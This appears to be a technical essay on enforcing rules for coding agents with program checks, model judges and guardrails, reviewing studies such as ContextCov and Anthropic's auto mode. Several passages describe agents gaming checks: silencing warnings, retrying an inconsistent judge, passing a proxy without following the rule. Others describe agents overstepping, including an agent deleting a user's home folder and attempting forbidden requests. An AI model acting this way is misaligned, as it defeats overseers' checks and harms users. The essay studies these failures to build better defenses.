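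The team can test for this problem by giving two maintainers the same ten borderline cases, along with any facts they ask for. If they still disagree, someone has to decide what the word covers. A better model can't find the right answer, because the team hasn't chosen one yet.

### A prefix check for R5

To enforce R5, a program needs answers to three questions:

| Question | Easy case | Hard case |
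|---|---|---|
| What is a storage key? | The text passed to `localStorage.getItem` | The name of a cookie that holds the same setting |
| Which component owns it? | Only the calendar has ever read or written it | Two components have shared it for years |
| What counts as use? | Reading or changing the value | Deleting every key when the user logs out |

Most keys in the booking application begin with a component's name, such as `calendar.view` or `notifications.muted`. A check can therefore use the prefix as a stand-in for ownership. A Tree-sitter query finds each storage call whose key is a plain string, and a short function compares that key with the name of the file:

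```python
from pathlib import Path

def check_r5(path, key):
    component = Path(path).stem       # src/ui/calendar.ts -> calendar
    owner = key.split(".")[0]         # calendar.view -> calendar
    return "allow" if owner == component else "warn"
```

This check gets both of the following lines wrong:

```typescript
// src/ui/calendar.ts
localStorage.getItem("schedule.view");

// src/ui/notifications.ts
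localStorage.getItem(`${activeScreen()}.view`);
```

The warning about the first line is a false positive. The team used to call the calendar "schedule", and it kept the old key so that users wouldn't lose their settings. The second line is a false negative. It reads `calendar.view` whenever the calendar is open, but the query misses it because the key isn't a plain string.

Giving the check a list of old keys and their owners would fix the false positive. For the second line, Rice's theorem means no analysis can always work out the key, but the check can warn whenever the code computes a key. It will then flag some harmless code, as a type system does.

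### Changing the rule or the design

The team can also rewrite R5 so that a program can check all of it: "Storage keys must be plain strings that begin with the file's name and a dot. `storage-keys.json` lists the exceptions." The new rule forbids some code that the old one arguably allowed, such as a backup tool that loops over every key, so the author has to decide whether that matters.

A change to the application's design can go further by giving each component its own storage object:

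```typescript
// src/ui/storage.ts
export function storageFor(component: string) {
  return {
    get: (name: string) =>
      localStorage.getItem(`${component}.${name}`),
    set: (name: string, value: string) =>
      localStorage.setItem(`${component}.${name}`, value),
  };
}
```

When the application starts, its startup file calls `storageFor("calendar")` and passes the result to the calendar. The calendar reads `view` from this object, which adds the prefix `calendar.` to every name the calendar uses. Two simple checks protect the design. Only `storage.ts` may mention `localStorage`, and only the startup file may import `storageFor`. If the notification panel depends on which view is open, the calendar has to provide a function that returns it, which is what VS Code's file means by a "proper API".

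Wellesley College's *Rice's Theorem Meets Program Analysis* (2007) gives conservative approximations and restricted systems as two practical responses to the theorem. Warning about every computed key is a conservative approximation. The storage object is a restricted system because the team accepts only code written in a form it can check. The startup file still determines which component gets which prefix, so a person should review changes to it.

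The redesign requires replacing the existing storage calls and moving the old `schedule.view` setting to a new key. In the team's invented month of agent work, agents broke R5 only once. Preventing that one violation probably wouldn't justify the work, but the redesign would also prevent human developers from making the same mistake.

### Passing a check without following the rule

R5 is meant to let developers change one component without breaking another. A check tests only a proxy for that purpose, so code can pass every storage check while two components still depend on each other in some other way.

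An agent can do this without intending to. The error message gives it a concrete condition to meet, and the shortest edit that meets the condition may not serve the rule's purpose. This is more likely when the rule gives no reason, and most rules don't. Adding patterns can catch more of these cases, but never all of them.

People therefore need to read a random sample of the changes that passed, because reviewing only the alarms can't reveal this problem. A small sample can be enough to find a common workaround, but it can't rule out a rare one.

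The team should also count suppressed warnings. Linters let a developer or an agent switch off a rule with a comment in the code, and Sharma's ContextCov lets developers mark checks as exceptions. If the count for one rule keeps rising, either the check is often wrong or agents are silencing it instead of fixing the code. The team can tell which by reading a few cases, especially if it requires a reason next to each suppression.

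### Model judges

ContextCov's model judge receives the rule's text, the code, its file path and the neighbouring code, and returns a verdict and an explanation. Sharma used GPT-5.2 as the judge in the survey of repositories.

A judge can recognise a storage access in forms nobody listed in advance, such as a call to a helper named `recallView`. But it has the same limits as any other program. Nothing in its input shows that the calendar used to be called "schedule", so it would have to guess who owns `schedule.view`. If the team hasn't decided whether a date picker is a component, the judge will choose an answer anyway, and the team may not notice. Adding a list of who owns each storage key and a few decided cases to its prompt would help with both problems.

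Sharma lets the judge issue only warnings, to leave the decision to a person and avoid false positives from an overly strict reading. ContextCov treats commands more strictly, which is sensible because a developer can read and correct the code of a command check, while a judge has no such code. Checks that use a judge, about a quarter of those in the survey, must call a model while the agent works, although Sharma writes that enforcement needs no such calls.

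Judges make many mistakes. In a newer version of the paper, Sharma used Claude Opus 4.5 for the related job of deciding which alarms were false, and its answers matched human ones in 85.4% of cases. The kappa score was 0.61, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In tests of VIGIL, the monitor for rules about order, a judge that received the whole trace missed a third of the runs that broke a rule.

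A judge can also give different answers to the same input. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, ran two reasoning models five times on the same task of picking the parts of a financial dashboard that a user's message referred to. GPT-5.5 changed its answer at least once for 37% of the samples, and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 26%.

Inconsistent verdicts would be a serious weakness in a judge that can block code. Suppose the judge catches a certain violation 80% of the time, and each attempt is independent. An agent that submits the same code up to five times then has a 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, chance of getting it through. Storing each verdict under a hash of the rule and the code would stop the agent from retrying identical code, but a small edit would still give it another attempt.

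### Why the judge rarely found violations

In Sharma's survey of 723 repositories, only 3% of the checks that used a judge found a violation, compared with about 30% of the others. Three unknown quantities determine such a figure. Let *v* be the share of rules that the code really breaks, *r* the share of those that the judge detects, and *f* the share of the remaining rules for which it raises a false alarm. Then:

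share of checks that find a violation = *v* × *r* + (1 − *v*) × *f*

If the judge raises no false alarms, a reported violation rate of 3% could mean that the code breaks 3% of the rules and the judge detects every violation, or that the code breaks 30% of the rules and the judge detects one violation in ten.

There is little evidence that projects follow rules about meaning unusually well. In the study of agent commits by Voria and colleagues, rules about architecture had some of the lowest compliance, although the study covered only 40 such rules. It seems more likely that the judge misses more breaches of rules about meaning. For example, recognising a breach of R5 may require the code of the other component, which the judge might not receive.

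The number of places each check examined could also affect how often it reported a violation. A Tree-sitter query can test every line of a repository, and a single match counts as a violation. If every place had the same small chance of being flagged, a check that examined about a twelfth as many places would report a violation 3% of the time instead of 30%. Sharma doesn't report how many pieces of code the judge received. The unverified 30% for the other checks is probably too high as well.

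### SCOPE: small questions joined by a program

A judge that receives a whole policy has to find the relevant facts, apply every clause and combine the results in one answer. Mazza and Levi, who work at the company Plurai, built SCOPE to divide up this work. It turns a policy into a Python program that uses ordinary functions to extract and count things, and asks a small model only narrow questions. For the original version of R5, such a program might look like this:

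```python
def check_r5(predict, change):
    for access in storage_accesses(change):         # ordinary code
        if access.owner == change.component:
            continue
        if predict("changes_other_component", access.code) == "yes":
            return "warn"                           # small model's answer
    return "allow"
```

The model never has to decide who owns a key, and a developer can find out which answer led to a warning.

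SCOPE starts with a program containing the whole policy as a single question, along with 39 to 103 human-labelled samples. Claude Opus 4.8 examines the program's mistakes, traces each one to a question or a line of code, and revises the program. It also creates new samples on which the program and the policy are likely to differ. A separate call to Opus labels each new sample without being given the intended label, and SCOPE keeps the sample only if the two labels match. Without these added samples, accuracy fell by about 4 to 6 percentage points on three of the four test tasks and didn't change on the other.

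A customer-service policy calls for a human agent after a customer raises the same unresolved request three times, not counting messages with new information that changes the situation. An early program misread this exception, applying it only to information that changes what the customer fundamentally needs. One of the samples, an invented conversation, exposed the error. In it, a customer asks for a refund for a blender that hasn't arrived, then reports that the tracking page shows someone signed for it. The program counted this message as a repeated request, although the situation had changed from a missing parcel to a disputed delivery.

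The four tasks were auditing another model's reviews of fitness messages, checking whether a support agent was right to hand a customer to a person or not, checking the plans of a research agent, and picking the dashboard items. The first three columns show the percentage of correct answers, and the last shows how closely the chosen items matched the correct ones:

| Model and method | Message reviews | Customer handovers | Research plans | Dashboard items |
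|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 nano, whole policy | 60 | 56 | 59 | 38 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, SCOPE program | 85 | 82 | 87 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, SCOPE program | 78 | 91 | 86 | 89 |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning, whole policy | 94 | 89 | 89 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with reasoning, whole policy | 96 | 78 | 89 | 83 |

SCOPE helped the small model a great deal. Mazza and Levi describe the best inexpensive models as comparable in accuracy to the reasoning models, which is fair overall but not for every combination. On message reviews, for example, DeepSeek scored 78%, far below the reasoning models' 94% and 96%. Running the programs cost 9 to 47 times less than using Gemini.

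The programs were also more stable, though a stable program can still make the same mistake every time. On the dashboard task, only 5 to 7% of samples got different answers across five runs with DeepSeek or a large Qwen model. But Mazza and Levi measured stability only on this task, and DeepSeek and Qwen ran without reasoning while GPT-5.5 and Gemini used it, so the small questions may not account for the whole difference.

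None of the tasks involved source code, so it isn't clear how well SCOPE would handle a rule like R5. SCOPE also can't supply missing facts or settle what a word means. Mazza and Levi acknowledge that a program's correctness depends on how the labelling model interprets the policy. At least that interpretation is written out in questions and code that the rule's author can review.

### Three guardrails run by a model

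Model judges can also review an agent's actions before they happen. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 580 invented office tasks, such as handling email, calendars and customer orders. Most of the researchers work at Vectara, which sells a platform for agents. Each of their three guardrails sends the conversation and the proposed tool calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5. One checks for missing or invalid arguments, one for a required call that the agent skipped, and one for redundant or irrelevant calls.

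If a guardrail flags a call, the agent receives the reason and can revise its plan up to twice. After that, the system blocks the call and alerts a person. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, the guardrails turned 30 of 151 failed tasks into successes (19.9%) and made 2 of the 429 successful tasks fail (0.5%). Across six models, they raised the overall score by 2.8 to 7.7 points. Adding safety instructions to the prompt was less effective than the guardrails for every model, and slightly lowered GPT-5.2 Pro's score.

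The results have several limitations. Sonnet 4.5 also generated the tasks and scored the answers, so the guardrails may share its blind spots and biases. Naik and colleagues checked 60 of its scores against human ones, and 56 matched. They didn't compare the guardrails with letting the agent try again without them, so chance may explain some of the 30 recoveries. The 0.5% figure also excludes wrong objections that the agent worked around.

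The low rate of spoiled tasks may not carry over to programming. Naik and colleagues removed every task with more than one equally good sequence of actions, which made it easier to tell a wrong call from an unusual one. A coding agent can usually fix a bug in several acceptable ways, so a model judge would have more chances to object to correct work.

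## Validating a check before it may block

ContextCov generated 781 Python checks for its trial on twelve repositories, and 780 of them parsed. But when people reviewed a sample of the violations the checks reported, they judged only 82.81% correct. If these checks could block, about one in six blocks would stop an agent that had done nothing wrong.

ContextCov tests each check before accepting it. The model that writes a check has to try it on samples and revise it if the alarms look false. An ordinary program then confirms that the code parses and completes a trial run. Rules about meaning get written criteria for a model judge instead of code, and for these the program confirms only that the criteria have the right format. These steps find broken code, but they don't involve the rule's author, who is the one person who knows what the rule means.

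### What a sample of alarms can show

Sharma had people blindly judge 384 of the 5,435 alarms that the checks had raised on existing code. Every alarm was equally likely to be sampled, so the 82.81% should be within about five percentage points of the figure for all 5,435.

Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with the people on 85.42% of the alarms, only slightly more than the 82.81% that a program accepting every alarm would have achieved. If the model gave a yes-or-no answer on the same 384 alarms, its kappa of 0.61 means that it rejected about 54 alarms that the people accepted, and accepted only about two that they rejected. A team that used this model to filter alarms would see very few false ones but would lose about a sixth of the real ones.

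A sample of alarms can measure precision but not recall, because a violation that raises no alarm never enters the sample. A check that never fires doesn't appear in the sample at all. This fault is common. Almost half of the generated Android checks that compiled but never passed their tests reported nothing.

Checks that fire often dominate a sample drawn from all alarms. Suppose one check raises 910 alarms, all correct, and nine others raise ten each, all false. The overall precision is 91%, yet nine of the ten checks are useless. A team deciding which checks may block needs to know the precision of each one, so it should read a fixed number of alarms per check, perhaps ten, instead of sampling from all of them together.

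A check's precision on old code may not carry over to an agent's new work either, because precision depends on how common violations are. For example, a check for R3 might find every violation and wrongly flag 0.5% of the other commits. If 12% of commits break R3, as in the booking team's hypothetical month, 96% of the check's alarms are correct. If only 0.29% do, the rate Ghimire and Damian found in agents' commits, 37% are correct.

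### Examples that follow, break and fall outside the rule

Before reading a generated check, someone who knows the rule should write down a few cases and the result each should give. For the reworded R3, which allows type-only imports and any route through the services, the list might be:

| Change to the booking application | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The calendar imports `services/booking`, which imports `db/bookings` | Kept |
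| The calendar imports only a type from `db/client` | Kept |
| The calendar imports `db/client` | Broken |
| The calendar imports `shared/data`, which re-exports `db/client` | Broken |
| One database file imports another | Not applicable |

The cases near the edge of the rule are the most useful. A crude check that searches UI files for imports from `src/db` would get the first and third rows right, but it would flag the type in the second row and miss the re-export in the fourth.

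TellOnce, the system that learns rules from users' corrections, automates this step. The model that proposes a check also writes three to nine cases. They include at least one that the rule doesn't cover, and both a compliant and a violating case for each point where the check will run. A separate model call receives the rule, the check and the cases, but not the expected results, and labels each case. If any label differs from the expected result, TellOnce rejects the check. If all match, it runs the check on every case, and every result has to be right. After a failure, the first model can revise its proposal for up to three rounds. If it still fails and the rule is clear, the agent gets the rule only as text.

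This test is strict, but it uses few cases. A check that gave the wrong answer in 20% of situations would pass nine randomly chosen cases 13% of the time, and three cases 51% of the time. Well-chosen cases catch more faulty checks than random ones. The bigger weakness is that models write both sets of labels, so if they misread the rule in the same way, the error will pass. Zhou and colleagues reduce this risk by hiding the first model's labels and reasoning from the second, but the rule's author can remove most of it by reading nine expected results.

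Cases can also give a rough idea of recall. Someone who hasn't read the check's code can plant, say, 20 differently written forbidden imports in copies of the project. If the check finds 17, its recall is 85% on the violations this person thought of, but agents may find other ways to break the rule.

### From old code to live work

The next step is to run the check on material the team already has. The check for R3 runs on the current code and past commits, and the checks for R1 and R4 run on the harness's record of old tool calls. Replaying old conversations exposed NOMOS's reversed payment rule.

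Someone then reads the alarms. If the code breaks the rule, the team can leave the old violation in place and have the check report only new ones. If the check is wrong, its author fixes it and adds the example to the test cases. If two developers can't agree whether the code breaks the rule, the rule needs rewording before validation continues.

After that, the check can run on live work, at first without showing the agent its warnings. It records what it would have blocked, and a person reads the record. The warnings are hidden at first because they change what agents do. An agent that receives a false warning may rewrite correct code to satisfy it, and the record will then look as if the check had found a real mistake. Once the silent record looks good, the team can show the warnings to the agent, and later consider letting the check block. The team should rerun the check on all the cases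 whenever its code changes.

### How rare false blocks have to be

A low error rate for each check can still add up to a high one for the agent. Suppose a project has 64 blocking checks, the average number of checks per repository in Sharma's survey, and each wrongly fires in 0.5% of tasks. If the errors are independent, the share of tasks with at least one false block is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^64 ≈ 27%

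To bring the share of tasks with a false block down to 5%, each check could wrongly block only about one task in 1,250. Reducing the number of blocking checks is much easier. With five checks, each with the same 0.5% error rate, about 2.5% of tasks have a false block. The errors may not be independent, since an unusual task can trigger errors in several checks at once. In that case, fewer tasks have a false block, but those tasks have more of them on average.

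Showing that a check has an error rate as low as 0.5% is also hard, because it takes about 600 trials without a mistake. If a check makes no mistakes in *n* trials, its highest plausible error rate, at the usual 95% confidence level, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. After 30 trials, that is 9.5%. (Yang, He and Zhou give 11.6% for 30 trials because they use a stricter, two-sided calculation.)

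A trial counts only if the rule applied, and in the invented example R3 applied to 25 of the booking team's tasks in a month. At that rate, collecting 600 trials from live work would take two years, which is another reason to replay old commits. Even so, most teams will have to decide whether a check may block before they know its error rate precisely.

### When to warn, ask or block

The decision depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is right, *V* the cost of a violation that goes ahead and *B* the cost of a wrong block. Blocking is cheaper on average than doing nothing if *p* × *V* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*, which means that

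*p* > *B* / (*B* + *V*)

The table uses the repair times from the invented month and assumes that a wrong block wastes 30 minutes. The cost for the production database is also invented.

| Rule | Cost of a violation, in minutes | Blocking pays if alarms are right more than |
|---|---:|---:|
| R2: async/await | 5 | 86% of the time |
| R4: tests before commit | 20 | 60% |
| R3: no database imports in UI | 90 | 25% |
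| No changes to the production database | 3,000 | 1% |

The formula compares blocking with doing nothing, but a warning is often better than either. If the agent reads the warning and fixes the code, the team avoids most of the harm, and a false warning takes less time to deal with than a false block. A warning works only if the agent can still undo what it did.

Putting reliability and reversibility together gives a simple starting point:

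| | The agent can undo the action | Nobody can undo the action |
|---|---|---|
| The check rarely errs | Block, if the refusal can name a quick correction; otherwise warn | Block |
| The check is often unsure | Warn | Ask a person, or block if nobody is available |

R1 belongs in the top left because the refusal can include the pnpm command. R5 belongs in the bottom left. ContextCov's strict reading of ambiguous rules makes the most sense in the right-hand column.

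Anthropic makes a similar distinction in auto mode, a setting in which a classifier model reviews Claude Code's actions so the user doesn't have to approve each one. According to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed*, the first version blocked production deployments, mass deletions in cloud storage and force pushes, which can overwrite other people's commits. It allowed Claude Code to edit files in the project's folder and install packages the project already listed.

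Local actions aren't always reversible, though. According to the Japanese trade site @IT, a user asked Claude Code in December 2025 to tidy up the packages in an old repository. Claude Code ran a command that deleted the user's whole home folder, including stored passwords, and nobody could recover the data.

Whether a command is reversible can also depend on the state of the project. For example, `git reset --hard` throws away uncommitted changes if there are any. Auto mode's classifier now receives the repository's git status before it classifies such a command. A hand-written check can also run `git status` and ask a person only if there are uncommitted changes.

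### How well people answer

People approve nearly every permission prompt, so asking a person may be less safe than it seems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably harmless, so these figures alone don't show that anyone approved something dangerous.

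To test that, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no damage, because only the text of the prompt had changed. The classifier judged the same commands.

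| | Stopped | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Testers | 143 of 1,053 | 13.6% |
| Classifier | 937 of 1,053 | 89% |

The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

In this experiment, a company tested its own product, and it published the results to support making that product the default. The testers weren't working on their own code and risked nothing, so developers with a real database to protect might be more careful. The experiment also used only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the classifier stops harmless ones. Anthropic's data from real use is consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their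 own mode, possibly based on the kind of work they were doing.

Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss. The testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, so adding a routine approval prompt behind an automatic check would have achieved very little.

People may do better with a different kind of question. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. This is only a hint, because users may reject plans more for taste than for danger. It suggests that the booking application should ask about only a few actions and state the consequence, as in "This deletes 1,204 bookings from the production database", instead of showing a bare command. Anthropic still tells users to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems, but given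 how its testers performed, that review shouldn't be a team's only protection.

### Exceptions, owners and reviews

Even a well-tested check will sometimes be wrong, so the team needs a way to grant exceptions without weakening the rule. Each exception should name the file or command it covers, the reason and an end date. In TellOnce, an agent can appeal against a verdict once before each reply by offering evidence, and a separate model call decides the appeal. A successful appeal applies only to that exact output, and the rule stays the same. If developers keep granting the same exception, the check's owner should change the check and add the example to its test cases.

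Each check needs an owner who can repair it or take away its power to block. Without an owner, developers who run into a faulty check will probably switch it off.

Changes to the rules need review as well. In Yang and colleagues' sample, 71.9% of changes to instruction files received no substantive review. The true share is probably higher, because the sample included only proposals with at least one comment from someone other than the author. One cause of the missing review seems to be that 69% of the proposals also changed other files. In a third of the whole sample, reviewers commented on other parts of the proposal but not on the instructions.

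AI reviewers don't fill this gap. Yang and colleagues gave three of them the full repositories and compared their reviews with 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised and the researchers had confirmed. Each AI reviewer found between 1.3% and 3.9% of the concerns, and together they found 6.9%. They may have raised other valid points, which this method doesn't count. They did especially badly on whether a rule should exist at all, which is the most important question before a rule becomes a blocking check. For example, of 20 comments in which human reviewers said a rule belonged in a hook or a linter instead of prose, the three AI reviewers found only one.

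Sharma recommends treating AGENTS.md as strictly as the files that define a project's automated builds, and testing the code against a changed rule before accepting the change. For the booking application, a proposal to change R3 should contain only the new wording, the new check and its cases. R3's owner should approve the proposal, and a second person should also approve it if an agent wrote it.

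### When a rule goes out of date

A rule can become wrong without anyone editing it, because the code around it changes. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a study of 441 company repositories, where 73.8% of AI configuration files never changed after their first commit. Busy projects have the problem too. For 24 days, an AGENTS.md file in the repository of Codex's command-line version included an instruction to update a document that no longer existed.

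Xu and Wu tested how coding agents handle outdated instructions. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might ask for `print` where the code used a logging library. Claude Code and Codex each added a feature to every project. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%.

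Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those. These results are also evidence against the idea that agents break rules like R2 mainly because they copy the code around them, although the projects had only three to eight modules each.

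Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's instruction file, telling agents to follow the existing code when the documentation conflicts with it and to report each conflict. The share of choices that followed the code rose to 91.4%, and Codex stopped rewriting working code.

The sentence assumes that the file is outdated, as it was in all 40 projects. In the booking application, the code may be outdated instead. If the team adopted R2 after years of using `.then()`, agents following the sentence would keep using `.then()`. Adopting only the request to report disagreements is safer, because it leaves the decision to a person. With the full sentence, both agents reported conflicts in every run.

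An outdated command can also appear to succeed without running any tests. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied three real instructions that code changes had made obsolete, in 732 runs with two models. One was a test command for a folder that the project had since moved. Agents used the old folder in 78 of the 80 runs in which the file still named it. They often piped the output through `tail`, which shows only the last lines, and the shell reported success although no tests had run. In 19 of the 40 such runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent's first attempt to test its own repair ran no tests.

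The agents usually noticed the error and recovered, so they fixed the bug in nearly every run. But no agent corrected the instruction file, so the error would remain for the next session. Correcting the line worked better than deleting it, because without the line Sonnet had to work out how to run the tests.

An outdated test command would be worse inside the check for R4. If the monitor accepted the piped version, it would allow untested commits. If it accepted only the exact command, which now fails, it would block every commit. The monitor should also confirm from the output that at least one test ran.

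A program can find some outdated rules. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a hook that runs at the start of each session and compares recent commits with a list of which files each document covers. If the files changed but the document didn't, the hook warns the agent. Since the agents in Mehtiyev's experiments never repaired the file, the warning should probably also go to the rule's owner.

Checks can go out of date silently too. If someone renames `src/db` to `src/data`, the check for R3 will find no imports from `src/db` and pass everything. Its test cases will still pass as well, because they use the old name. A short test that runs with the project's other tests can prevent this:

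```python
from pathlib import Path

def test_r3_folders_exist():
    for folder in ["src/ui", "src/services", "src/db"]:
        assert Path(folder).is_dir(), f"R3 names {folder}, which is missing"
```

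## Measuring whether enforcement helps

A check can report only real violations and still not improve an agent's work. The agent might have fixed the mistake anyway, or it might break something else while satisfying the check. Testing whether checks help requires giving agents the same tasks with and without them and comparing the results. Sharma did this with ContextCov on 300 programming tasks.

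### ContextCov on 300 tasks

The tasks come from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the project as it was before developers fixed the issue. When the agent finishes, the benchmark runs tests that pass only if the issue is resolved.

These issues are older than instruction files, so Sharma had a language model write an AGENTS.md for each project. The model could use only rules it found in contributor guides, linter settings and build scripts. The files ranged from 23 lines for scikit-learn to 255 for pylint, and ContextCov turned them into 788 checks of all four kinds.

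GPT-5.2 wrote the code in a harness called OpenCode, with AGENTS.md in its prompt in every condition. In the file-only condition, it got no feedback on compliance. In the model-critic condition, Claude Opus 4.5 compared each proposed change with AGENTS.md and returned comments. In the ContextCov condition, the feedback came from the executable checks. GPT-5.2 had up to five rounds of correction in both conditions with feedback.

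| | File only | Model critic | ContextCov |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Changes with no detected violation | 201 (67.0%) | 151 (50.3%) | 265 (88.3%) |
| Violations per change | 0.62 | 1.01 | 0.14 |
| Issues resolved | 159 (53.0%) | 157 (52.3%) | 172 (57.3%) |
| Issues resolved with no detected violation | 110 (36.7%) | 85 (28.3%) | 156 (52.0%) |
| Average feedback rounds | none | 2.85 | 1.67 |
| Tasks that used all five rounds | none | 85 | 29 |
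| Average time per task | 328 s | 461 s | 422 s |

### The same checks gave the feedback and the score

Agents in the ContextCov arm could keep revising until the alarms stopped, and the same checks then counted the violations. The 88.3% therefore shows mainly that an agent can satisfy a check once it knows what the check flags. Rewriting correct code to silence a false alarm would count as an improvement, and a violation that no check can detect wouldn't be counted. About 17% of the alarms in Sharma's sample on old code were false. If the same share of alarms on the agents' changes were false, about 32 of the 186 violations counted in the file-only arm weren't real.

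The gap is too large to be due to chance. Only 35 of the changes made with ContextCov had a violation, so at most 35 tasks could have had a violation with ContextCov but none with the file alone. Even in that worst case, the two arms would have differed on 134 tasks, and ContextCov would have done better on 99 of them.

Sharma also measured the arms differently. In the ContextCov arm, shims blocked forbidden commands before they ran. In the others, Sharma ran the checks after the agent had finished, when a breach of a rule like R1 would usually leave no evidence. Sharma reports that ContextCov eliminated violations of command rules, but a working shim guarantees this result whatever the agent tries to do.

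The critic's compliance figure is probably an error. As a second opinion, Sharma also ran the Opus critic over the finished changes from all three arms:

| Changes from | Clean according to the checks | Violations per change | Clean according to the critic | Complaints per change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| File only | 201 of 300 | 0.62 | 87 of 298 | 1.15 |
| Model critic | 151 of 300 | 1.01 | 151 of 300 | 1.01 |
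| ContextCov | 265 of 300 | 0.14 | 88 of 292 | 1.15 |

The checks and the critic disagree widely about the other two arms, so their exact agreement on this one is unlikely to be a coincidence. The paper doesn't explain the match. The average of 1.01 is close to the critic's other averages and far from ContextCov's 0.14, so the most likely explanation is that the critic's counts ended up in the columns for the checks. If so, the trial has no figure from the checks for this arm, and nothing supports Sharma's conclusion that a critic leaves agents less compliant than no feedback.

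The critic also scored the other two arms. Its score for ContextCov is the only compliance score from a tool that wasn't used in ContextCov's feedback, and it shows almost no improvement. The critic rated 30.1% of changes clean with ContextCov, compared with 29.2% with the file alone. Sharma concludes that the critic flags things unrelated to the rules. That may be right, but human scoring would have settled the question.

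### Whether the checks helped resolve issues

The benchmark's tests played no part in the feedback, so they are a fairer measure. ContextCov resolved 13 more issues than the file alone. Since every arm had the same tasks, the right comparison ignores tasks with the same result in both arms and looks at the rest. ContextCov alone resolved 22 issues, and the file-only arm alone resolved 9. If the two arms were equally good, each of these 31 tasks would be like a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction is:

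p = 2 × [C(31,0) + C(31,1) + … + C(31,9)] / 2^31 ≈ 0.029

Here C(31,k) is the number of ways to choose *k* tasks out of 31. The same calculation for all three pairs gives:

| Comparison | Only the first resolved it | Only the second resolved it | p | p, corrected for three comparisons |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ContextCov and file only | 22 | 9 | 0.029 | 0.088 |
| ContextCov and model critic | 32 | 17 | 0.044 | 0.133 |
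| Model critic and file only | 23 | 25 | 0.89 | 1 |

Sharma used an approximate version of the test, got p-values of 0.031 and 0.046 for the first two comparisons, and concluded that enforcement improves correctness. But making three comparisons increases the probability that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 by chance. The usual correction multiplies each p-value by three, which raises both of these above 0.05. Holm's method is less strict, but it also finds neither result significant because it applies the same threshold to the smallest p-value. Sharma acknowledges that the tests were not corrected for multiple comparisons.

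The gain is also concentrated in two of the twelve projects. The number of resolved issues rose by 9 on Django's 114 tasks and by 5 on sympy's 77, but fell from 55 to 54 on the 109 tasks from the other ten projects, for a net gain of 13. Pylint, which had the most checks, went from three of six issues resolved to none.

Agents' results also vary from run to run. Agents with the model critic and agents with only the file resolved nearly the same number of issues, but their outcomes differed on 48 tasks. The trial counts one run per task in each arm, so the file-only agent may have been able to solve some of ContextCov's 22 wins on another attempt. Extra rounds of work may also have helped ContextCov's agents, since an agent that reopens its code to fix a naming violation may notice a bug. The critic's agents had even more rounds and gained nothing, which is some evidence against this explanation,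 although a critic's comments could distract an agent from the issue.

The trial gives better evidence that the checks did little harm than that they helped. After adjusting for the three comparisons, the plausible effect on the share of issues resolved ranges from a loss of about 0.1 percentage points to a gain of 8.7. This range assumes that the tasks are independent, but issues from the same project probably aren't.

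With ContextCov, agents resolved 58.9% of issues when their change had no violations and 45.7% when it did. With the instruction file alone, the figures were 54.7% and 49.5%. The larger gap for ContextCov doesn't fit Sharma's explanation that violations go together with failed fixes in the two baseline arms but hardly at all in ContextCov's. Chance could explain either gap.

### What the feedback cost

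ContextCov increased the average time per task by 29% and the median by 30% compared with the file alone. Generating the feedback took 28 seconds per task, compared with 134 seconds for the critic.

Sharma's summary also reports a 3.4 times lower feedback cost for ContextCov, measured as the amount of feedback text per resolved issue. The critic used 5.84 million characters for 157 resolved issues, or about 37,200 each, and ContextCov used 1.89 million for 172, or about 11,000 each. The ratio compares text rather than money spent, and it leaves out the model calls that generated the checks. Its baseline is the critic, and a team that currently gives no feedback would pay more with ContextCov.

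### A rules file and a gate

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) set out to compare a written instruction file directly with enforcement. Dhuri published the hypotheses and analysis code before the experiment began, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. The agents were Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. They worked on small Python web applications with no instruction file, with a 278-word file of rules, or with a neutral file of about the same length with no checkable rules.

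Three of the agents also faced tasks with a boundary they weren't supposed to cross. On most of these tasks, a gate stood between the agent and a simulated service, an ordinary program with a fixed list of forbidden requests. Agents tried to make a forbidden request in 5 of the 90 steps behind the gate, 3 of the 45 steps without the rules file and 2 of the 45 with it. All five cases involved OpenCode, and the gate blocked every forbidden request.

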